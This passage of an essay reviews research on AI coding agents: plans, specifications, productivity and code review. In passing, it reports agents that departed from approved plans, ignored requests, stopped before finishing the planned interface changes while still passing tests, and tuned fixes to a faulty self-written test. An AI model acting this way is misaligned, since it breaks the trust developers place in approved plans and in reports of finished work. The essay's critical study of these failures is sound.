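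Next, the developer corrects the draft. One participant decided that bookmarks should stay in the trash for 30 days and users should see how many days remained. The task had left automatic deletion optional, so this was a new decision about how the product should behave. Another wanted deleted bookmarks to stay in the search index but not appear in results. A third had the agent plan a shared piece of code instead of 83 separate edits. The agent revises the plan after each set of corrections until the developer approves it.

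The agent edits the program only after that. It built the 30-day countdown and the search filter as planned, but it didn't follow the plan for the shared code. It wrote that code, used it in one place, and added separate filters across 34 files. A developer who approves a plan still has to check whether the agent followed it.

Plan mode also covers only part of Irwin's loop, in which a programmer compares what she intended with what the code does. When she approves a plan, the agent hasn't written the code yet, so she has no new behaviour to compare.

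### Do agents work better with a plan?

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested how plans affect agents when no person is involved. It analysed 21,120 runs, and in most of them an agent tried to fix one of 500 real bugs from SWE-bench. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and check the fix. The researchers also tried removing the plan, dropping or adding steps, changing their order, and repeating the plan every five steps.

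Without a plan, all four language models tested fixed fewer bugs. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which mostly followed similar steps anyway, presumably because they had learned them in training. Repeating the plan during the run helped, probably because a long record of files and error messages otherwise crowds out the original instructions.

Agents often did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced it less often than they did without a plan, and they fixed notably fewer bugs. The omission seems to have discouraged a useful step. Adding a sensible step could also hurt performance. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when the plan included running the project's existing tests first, perhaps because their long output distracted it from the bug.

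Some of the harm had little to do with planning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote commands in the wrong format in 349 cases when the plan omitted the reproduction step, but it did the same in 413 cases when the only change was an extra instruction to summarise the work at the end. Its poor results are better evidence that the model was easily disrupted by changes to its instructions than that those plans were bad.

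To measure how closely agents followed the plan, Liu and colleagues calculated

compliance = (steps covered × correct order × no extra steps)^(1/3),

where each factor is a score between 0 and 1. An agent that finds the code and fixes the bug, but never reproduces the bug or checks the fix, covers half the planned steps and gets 0.5. It also gets 0.5 for order, because only two of the four steps appear in their proper sequence. It adds no other steps, so its last factor is 1 and its overall score is 0.63. A score that looks moderately good can therefore mean the agent skipped half the plan.

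| Model | Bugs fixed | Compliance when it fixed the bug | Compliance when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Except for GPT-5 mini, agents followed the plan slightly more closely in successful runs than in failed ones, but the difference was significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini skipped steps on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so its lower compliance in successful runs doesn't mean that following the plan hurt its performance.

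Following the plan sometimes hurt. For each model, there were between 4 and 16 bugs that it reliably fixed only without a plan. With the plan, the agent tried to reproduce the bug, wrote a faulty test, and then kept changing its fix to satisfy that test.

The experiment is good evidence that instructions affect how agents work, but weak evidence about a programmer's own planning, because the instructions gave the same general procedure for every bug and nobody had thought about the particular problem. Most of the models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may need less guidance of this kind, since performance without the procedure dropped least for the two models that had already learned it.

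### Do people read the plans?

An agent's plan gives a programmer a chance to catch a misunderstanding, but only if she reads it. Before building their tool, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, mostly from large software companies. Six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or simply approving them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the result later. One of the ten said that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

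Even careful readers of a plan could miss what the agent didn't know. One interviewee described a plan that a network restriction made impossible. The agent had overlooked the restriction because it was buried in another team's documentation. Another interviewee said some constraints existed only "in someone's head". The shop's unreliable bank is the same kind of problem. A newcomer who didn't know about the bank could read every word of a plan that removes the payment check and see nothing wrong.

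Felder and colleagues designed Waypoint to make such problems easier to find. It labels the plan's assumptions, shows whether the agent found evidence for them, presents important decisions alongside the alternatives the agent rejected, and lists checks for the finished code. It hides details that only the agent needs until the reader opens them. Developers can comment on any part of the plan without describing it in a chat.

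Sixteen developers, most of whom used AI daily, each planned one Karakeep feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of task and tool. Agents then implemented all the approved plans without further help.

| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on review and revision, including waiting | 18.0 min | 8.2 min |
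| Feeling of control, out of 5 | 4.13 | 3.25 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, out of 5 | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Corrections or additions to the program's behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| Traceable requests that the agent carried out | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |
| Time the agent took to implement the plan | 21.7 min | 15.0 min |
| Cost of the implementation | $4.15 | $3.29 |

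Developers using Waypoint asked for more changes that mattered to the product, and agents carried out more of them. But six of the seven requests that agents ignored after ordinary planning concerned tests, final checks or working in small steps. Waypoint also told the agent to run such checks and record the results as it coded, so those instructions may explain much of the difference in how many requests agents carried out.

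Fifteen of the 16 participants said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but using it made no significant difference to their quiz scores. The quiz had only three questions, two of them about the existing code, so it could easily have missed a better understanding of the plan. Still, the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about how much time AI saved them, and people could also be wrong about how much they understand. A clear plan could make someone more willing to approve an agent's work without making them better at judging it.

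The study doesn't show whether planning is better than not planning, because every participant planned both features. The researchers also had agents implement the features 16 times without a plan. All 16 programs passed the tests for the required behaviour, as did all 32 programs written with plans. This suggests current agents can often implement a clear, self-contained feature without a reviewed plan. However, the tests did not cover the visible interface, and one program passed them all even though the agent had stopped before making the planned web and mobile changes.

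Nobody in the study knew Karakeep's code beforehand, so the study can't show how much a maintainer's mental model of the code helps her review a plan. According to the argument for mental models, this is where they should help most.

### How experienced developers plan

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers use agents and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. All of them had at least three years of professional experience. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which people trust an agent's code without reviewing it carefully.

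Eleven of the 13 developers were designing something new, and the other two were only fixing bugs. All eleven kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. One developer gave the agent a long, detailed prompt but told it to "do just step 1", so that it would not rush through the rest.

How closely the developers watched the code depended partly on how well they knew the subject. Nine developers working in their own area of expertise reviewed every change the agent made. Three others on unfamiliar tasks set the requirements and let the agent lead, though they watched its decisions and tested the results. One of these three reviewed the agent's plan to make sure each part could be tested. General knowledge of software can therefore help with planning even without a detailed mental model of the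 program.

These observations show that experienced people plan, but not that planning makes them successful. Each session lasted 45 minutes, and the study had no comparison group. The survey deliberately recruited people interested in AI coding tools.

People seem to delegate more as they get used to agents. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports that early adopters in 2025 clearly separated their own role from the agent's, even when the agent did more of the work. In 2026, most developers still viewed accountability the same way, but a large majority of agent users said they delegated more as they gained experience.

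In 2025, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied a much larger group, the users of Cursor's agent. According to Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, he found that experienced developers tended to write more plans before coding and accepted more of the agent's code. The difference in planning was small. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that a developer with one standard deviation more experience was only 1.6 percentage points more likely to send the agent planning messages before it wrote any code.

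RDEL reports that people who planned first also accepted more of the agent's code. Their plans may have led the agent to write what they wanted, but they may also have been better at describing tasks in general, or have chosen tasks that suited the agent. Accepting code also doesn't prove that it works or that it saved time. The 39% rise in merged pull requests mentioned earlier also comes from Sarkar's research, but it concerns introducing the agent, not planning.

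### What happens to written specifications

Spec-driven development spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro lead developers through a series of documents, usually a specification of what the software should do, a technical plan and a list of tasks. The agent then writes the code.

In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub projects. The project count overstates how many teams have adopted the practice, because one account, which generates apps automatically, owned 13,749 of the projects. To learn how people work with specifications, the researchers interviewed 21 practitioners, read Reddit discussions, and examined 266 of the more popular and active projects.

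Most practitioners thought specifications made agents more reliable. They said they debugged less and could leave agents to work on larger tasks. But models had improved at the same time, and the practitioners could not tell how much of the difference came from specifications. One team on Reddit that compared spec-driven development with ordinary prompting wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Its spec-driven runs took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

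Agents wrote most of the drafts, and most interviewees who had not built their own tool read only parts of them or had another agent review them. If the same agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can spread to all three. At the online shop, for example, all three could treat a missing reply from the bank as a failed payment.

A good specification can also stop matching the program. Suppose it says that customers stay logged in for 30 minutes. The agent might set 60 by mistake, or the team might later choose 60 and forget to update the file. A check that compares the two can find the mismatch, but someone still has to know which number is right. In the 266 projects, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit. Those files weren't necessarily out of date, because many described a single finished change, and the count misses edits made before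 a file moved to a new folder.

Some practitioners benefited most from the conversation that produced the document. The agent's questions, or a draft based on a misreading of their request, made them notice what they had not yet decided. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come mainly from people stating their goals before they delegate, and less from the agent having a specification. If so, a developer could get much the same benefit from plan mode or thinking the problem through alone.

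### Do better specifications mean fewer bugs?

The most striking numbers in favour of specifications come from Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*. They scored the specifications, plans and task lists of 114 open-source projects out of 30, giving up to three points for each of ten qualities, such as whether each requirement was clear and checkable.

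Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the median project with a score of at least 23, compared with 20.4% in the median project with a score of 18 or less. The difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that better specifications prevent bugs.

The projects differed in many other ways. High-scoring projects had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 for low-scoring ones, and more than twice as many commits. A large team may write better specifications because more people need them, and it may have more reviewers to catch mistakes before they reach the main copy of the code. Claudino and colleagues did not adjust for these differences, and they acknowledge that larger projects may invest more in specifications.

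A lower share of bug fixes also may not mean fewer bugs. If one project has 20 bug fixes among 98 commits and another has 20 among 170, the shares are 20.4% and 11.8%, although both have the same number of fixes. The second project may just have added more features. The researchers counted a commit as a fix if its message started with a word such as "fix" or "hotfix", so the result also depends on how each team labels its work.

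The study's more direct measure of bugs gave weaker results. An automatic code checker found a median of 0.235 bugs per thousand lines in the high-scoring projects and 0.248 in the low-scoring ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all projects, higher scores correlated weakly with fewer bugs (−0.18). High-scoring projects also had less complex code, which was the most consistent result.

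All 114 projects used specifications to guide agents, so the study can't show what happens when agents work without specifications. It compares good specifications with poor ones at roughly one point in time, and doesn't establish that the good specifications came before the low rate of bug fixes.

### The missing trial

No trial seems to have randomly assigned developers to form their own mental model or plan before using AI and then measured the time they took or the quality of their work. The advice to do so may still be right, but the evidence supports it only indirectly.

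Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment that would go a long way towards testing it. Some developers would write a specification and give it to the agent. Others would write one but keep it from the agent, and a third group would write none. A useful fourth group could give the agent a specification that another agent had written and no person had read. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

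| Group | Planning | Rest of the task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No specification | 0 min | 100 min | 100 min |
| Developer writes it, agent never sees it | 20 min | 70 min | 90 min |
| Developer writes it, agent uses it | 20 min | 65 min | 85 min |
| Agent writes it, developer never reads it | 5 min | 90 min | 95 min |

In this example, writing a specification saves 30 minutes of later work even if the agent never sees it, presumably because the developer gives better instructions and spots mistakes sooner. Giving the document to the agent saves only five more minutes, so most of the benefit would come from the developer's thinking. If the second and third rows were 120 and 85 minutes, giving the agent the document would matter much more.

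Researchers would also have to check the finished code, since a developer who hasn't worked out what she wants may finish quickly by accepting code that does the wrong thing. They should include people who already know the program, because those people's mental models may make a written plan less necessary for them but more useful to the agent.

### When people skip planning

Practitioners mostly decide whether to plan by the size of the task. Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees commonly skipped specifications for small changes, bug fixes, prototypes and one-off scripts. Some of Felder's interviewees also sent small changes straight to an agent because planning would slow them down. On larger features, one of them explained, "uncertainties and inaccuracies increase", so planning can catch more problems.

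Urgency is another reason developers skip planning. One said that when a live system needs an emergency fix, "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow." Others did not yet know what they wanted, so they built a prototype first to clarify their ideas, much as Bray had learned which design he needed by writing the code.

These reasons are sensible, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. One practitioner warned that a small change might affect ten other features. Deleting the shop's payment check, for example, would change only a few lines. Some practitioners therefore based the decision on how much harm a failure would cause.

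Suppose a careful review of the plan takes ten minutes longer than a quick glance, which is about the difference between Waypoint and ordinary plan mode. If a misunderstanding takes an hour to repair, the extra review saves as much time as it takes when it prevents one misunderstanding in every six tasks. If the repair takes ten hours, preventing one in every sixty is enough. A three-line change to the payment code could easily justify the extra ten minutes, while a much longer script that makes a chart for one meeting might not.

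## Does faster coding lead to more finished software?

Faster coding seems to lead to somewhat more finished software, but the increase is much smaller than the increase in code. Two large studies from 2026 tracked output from lines of code to finished projects or releases, and both found that most of the gain had disappeared by the last stage. A third study, of a company that doubled its pull requests, found little sign of harm but did not measure how much software the company finished.

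### Inside 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026. It links activity on GitHub to Jira, where many companies list their engineers' tasks. A task counts as finished once its code is running in the live product. The paper also counts finished "epics", which are whole projects or features.

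They used difference-in-differences, with firms that adopted AI later or never did as the comparison group.

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change |

"Assistants" here means the earlier tools that suggest code or answer questions in a chat. For agents, the data rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%. Finished work could still have risen by a useful amount, such as 8%, but not by as much as pull requests did.

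Engineers could have done more work without finishing more tasks. Chen and Stratton checked whether tasks had become larger, using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one, and found no change. Jellyfish, commenting on an earlier version of the study, suggested that engineers might spend the time they save on more testing or on cleaning up old code, which these predictions might not detect.

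Firms could also have finished the same work with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, but their estimate for engineers rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A firm that did the same work with 10% fewer engineers would get 11% more work from each of them.

The method assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the firms they are compared with. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by pointing out that a firm has to get through security checks, legal approval and a pilot before it can introduce a tool, and that the time this takes varies for reasons that probably have little to do with the firm's growth. That is a good reason to trust comparisons between firms that adopted a few months apart, but it is less convincing for firms that never adopted, or for a firm that introduced agents while reorganising its teams.

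On 14 November, Chen and Stratton updated the study with data up to August 2026 from 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) says in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the new version supports the view that companies now produce code faster than developers can read it.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues studied individuals instead of firms, following more than 100,000 developers on public GitHub. They estimated that AI tools together raised commits by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. Each total adds up the effects of successive generations of tools. For releases, completion tools contributed about 10 percentage points and agents about 20. Agents that work alone add nothing directly to the increase in releases, because they can't publish one.

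Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If output at one stage is multiplied by A, and people do no extra work at the next stage, output there is multiplied by

(0.75 ÷ A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The cube comes from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort. At 0.25, extra code helps a little, but even an unlimited amount would raise output at the next stage by only 59%.

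The table applies the formula one stage at a time, starting from the measured rise in lines of code. The agents here are those that work alongside a developer.

| Stage | Completion, measured | Completion, formula | Agents, measured | Agents, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | | +741% | |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% | +58% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +32% |
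| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% |

The formula fits completion tools fairly well, but Demirer and colleagues chose its numbers to fit them. For agents, it predicts roughly a third to a half of the measured gains. The researchers take this as a sign that agents also help with the later stages, for example by summarising changes for review. They think the gap between code and releases may narrow as tools take on more of that work. The formula also assumes that people do as much work at each later stage as before, but a developer who spends less time writing code could spend more time reviewing it.

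The estimate for releases is less certain than the one for commits. It covers only developers who had published something in the weeks before they adopted the tool, about 2,800 of the 17,000 Claude Code users in the study, so it excludes anyone who published a first program thanks to AI. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while users of OpenAI's Codex showed no measurable change, perhaps because different kinds of people chose the two tools. The effect on releases also grew gradually over 30 weeks, so it may have kept growing after the study ended.

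People don't necessarily use more software when more is published. Before agents became common, developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month. In April 2026, they released about 100,000. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or people don't find them.

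### A company that doubled its pull requests

The results from the 802 developers that He and colleagues followed are more encouraging. Active developers at this company opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues attribute about a 1.46-fold increase to each developer's own adoption and use of AI. The rest of the rise occurred across all developers at the same time, so the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI.

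Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave gains of 14% and 18%. Neither gain was statistically significant, though these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Heavy users gained far more than light users, but high output may partly explain heavy use.

The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, but developers opened so many more pull requests that reversals per developer still rose by about 40%. Programmers can also fix a faulty change instead of reversing it, so He and colleagues looked for extra bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes. They found none, but they could not see whether a fix concerned the same files. These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they wouldn't reveal code that becomes hard to change a year later.

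The company could merge so many changes partly because it reviewed them differently. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

### Do the studies conflict?

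All three studies found more pull requests. Chen and Stratton also counted finished tasks, and Demirer and colleagues counted releases, but He and colleagues counted neither. At the company they studied, pull requests whose titles described a new feature roughly doubled. The company may have shipped twice as many features, or it may have needed more pull requests for each one. He and colleagues say that their checks do not show what the added code was worth.

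The 20% rise in releases among people who used agents may be consistent with the rise of at most 12% in finished work among firms that adopted them, because a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers ignore the tool. If agents let each user finish 20% more and half of a firm's engineers use them, the firm's output rises by 10%, which is within Chen and Stratton's range. If half of engineers use agents, Chen and Stratton's 23% rise in pull requests would also mean a 46% rise per user, the same as He and colleagues' main estimate.

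The settings also differ. He and colleagues studied a company that was keen on AI, put no limit on spending and had many new projects, so they regard their estimate as closer to an upper bound than to a typical result. AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated gain was 12% and not statistically significant. The argument about mental models predicts this difference, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which could explain it too.

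### How review can use up the saving

Suppose a piece of work takes 100 hours, with 30 spent on coding, 15 on review, and 55 on everything else, such as deciding what to build, testing it and releasing it. The 30 hours are in line with an estimate by the consultancy Bain, cited in *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved*, that writing and testing code takes 25–35% of the work.

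| | Coding | Review | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 | 15 | 55 | 100 |
| Coding time halves | 15 | 15 | 55 | 85 |
| Coding time halves, review time rises by half | 15 | 22.5 | 55 | 92.5 |
| Coding time halves, review time doubles | 15 | 30 | 55 | 100 |

A team might spend 30% of its time writing code and 15% reviewing it. If AI halves coding time but makes review take 50% longer, the same work takes 92.5% of the original time. The team can then finish about 8% more in the same hours, even though its programmers accurately report that they write code twice as fast. If review time doubles instead, the team finishes no more than it did before.

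In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart. They found that 82% reported spending less time writing code, and that engineers' focus had shifted from creating code to checking it.

Review can also delay finished work even when it takes no more hours, because changes have to wait for a reviewer. Suppose programmers at the online shop submit 9 pull requests a week and their reviewers can handle 10. Agents then raise the number submitted to 12. The team now merges 10 a week, 11% more than before, although it writes 33% more. The queue grows by two pull requests a week, so after ten weeks 20 are waiting. To stop the queue from growing, the team has to find more reviewers, write less code or review it less thoroughly.

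Chen and Stratton's results fit this account. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review is a bottleneck. However, the timing alone doesn't establish that slower review kept finished work from rising. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* lists more bottlenecks, including product decisions, design reviews, legal compliance and release processes. If those steps were already the slowest, faster code review would not have helped much either.

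### Have agents changed how people review?

Comparing code reviews before and after a team adopts agents can mislead, because reviewing habits may also be changing in teams without agents. Awan (2026), in a study presented at the software engineering conference ESEM, followed 669 developers in 103 open-source repositories before and after agents came into use. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development.

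After accounting for those trends, Awan found that developers who worked with agents wrote pull request descriptions that were 77% longer and tested their work slightly more. He found no sign that they put less effort into coding. Longer descriptions could help a reviewer understand a change, unless an agent wrote them and nobody checked them.

This result is a reason for caution about He and colleagues' figures on review, which come from a single company with no comparison company. Some of the fall in human review there might have happened without AI, but AI very likely played some part, since AI reviews jumped at the same time. Awan's comparison also has a weakness, because developers in repositories without visible agents may have used AI privately.

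Other data from open-source projects suggest that review depends heavily on who submits the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public repositories of organisations that develop AI. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI received a human review, a share that stayed roughly the same from early 2024. Pull requests with traces of AI were typically reviewed less often, by about 8 percentage points, but the gap vanished after adjusting for differences between contributors. For a group called fleet operators, whose work is much more automated, the rate fell below 30%. This group already got less review than others before agents were in use, at about 50%.

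Awan and Chen and Stratton reached opposite results on review speed, with faster reviews in open-source projects and slower ones in firms. A volunteer who maintains a free library may accept a change with little review or ignore it, while a company may require approval before code reaches customers. Even within the one company that He and colleagues studied, many changes skipped human review, yet AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from a person's first review to merging.

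### Do reviewers lack a mental model of the code?

Reviews may be slow partly because reviewers have to build a mental model of code that nobody wrote by hand. A reviewer used to be able to ask the author why a change worked as it did. Experiments on comprehension suggest that programmers who delegate work often understand it poorly, so the reviewer may have to work out the reasons alone. For example, if a pull request at the online shop removes the payment check, the programmer may only be able to tell the reviewer that the agent called it redundant, which doesn't help much.

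None of these studies tested this hypothesis directly. The best evidence for it is that the 20% delay in He and colleagues' company remains when they compare changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. AI-written changes also received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, as we would expect if reviewers were asking questions to understand the code. But these results could also mean that people gave agents harder tasks, and the time from first review to merging includes hours when the reviewer was doing something else.

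Chen and Stratton found that more changes needed revision, possibly simply because agents made more mistakes. The number of pull requests could explain much of the rest. A reviewer with twice as many will take longer to return to each one, even if every author understands their code perfectly.

Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. The trial by Borg and colleagues found no clear sign that newcomers take longer to extend code written with AI. *On Autopilot* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review. Among these people, those with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for work done without AI. If reviewers were slow because they had to make up for what authors didn't understand, we would expect these outsiders'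 changes to take longest. The outsiders may have sent in easier changes, but their reviewers are very unlikely to have built detailed mental models.

Pull requests doubled at the company He and colleagues studied, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the hypothesis, that every merged change requires a person to understand it. Approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Perhaps most of the changes needed little understanding. Or the reviewers may have put off understanding them until someone has to change the code again, in which case that work would come after the study ended.

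An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give every reviewer the same change, containing planted faults, and the same amount of other work. They would randomly assign each reviewer an author to question, who had either written the code by hand or delegated it to an AI assistant. If the author's understanding matters, the two groups of reviewers should differ in active reading time or in the number of faults they catch. If the groups don't differ, companies should look for the cause of slow reviews in the number of changes or the quality of the code.

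### Could AI review remove the limit?

According to *Agentic Code Review*, GitHub reports that Copilot has carried out more than 60 million code reviews and that an AI agent takes part in over a fifth of all reviews on the site. The company that He and colleagues studied merged far more code with AI review, without an obvious rise in reversals. This is evidence that human review need not limit the number of merged changes, at least for a while and at a company with plenty of new code.

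It is weaker evidence that AI review catches what a person would have caught. The company did not randomly assign changes to AI or human reviewers, and people still reviewed about two thirds of them. A fair test would randomly send some low-risk changes to AI review alone, then spend at least several months tracking faults and how long later changes take.

An AI reviewer would still struggle to catch some faults even if it read code better than any person. If nobody recorded why the shop checks for an earlier payment, neither the agent that deletes the check nor the agent that reviews the deletion has that information, even if the reviewer is a model from another company. A team that relies on AI review therefore has more reason to write such information down.

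Review also teaches programmers about each other's code. A programmer who reads a colleague's change updates her mental model of the system, and she loses that opportunity when an AI reviewer approves the change instead. The team may save hours now but have fewer people who can handle an unusual failure later. He and colleagues suggest that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep track of which code people no longer read.

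In the earlier example, most of the work would remain even if AI did all the reviewing. If AI also halved coding time, the total would fall from 100 hours to 70, so programmers could finish 1.43 times as much in the same time. If coding took no time either, 55 hours would remain, and they could finish at most 1.82 times as much. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that AI speeds up execution, the middle of software development, but that deciding what to build and delivering it will remain hard to automate even as models improve.

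That may be too pessimistic about delivery, since an agent can already run tests and prepare a release. Decisions are harder to hand over to an agent. For example, someone at the shop has to decide what a customer sees while nobody knows whether the bank took the money. An AI reviewer can't check the code against that decision until the team has made it.
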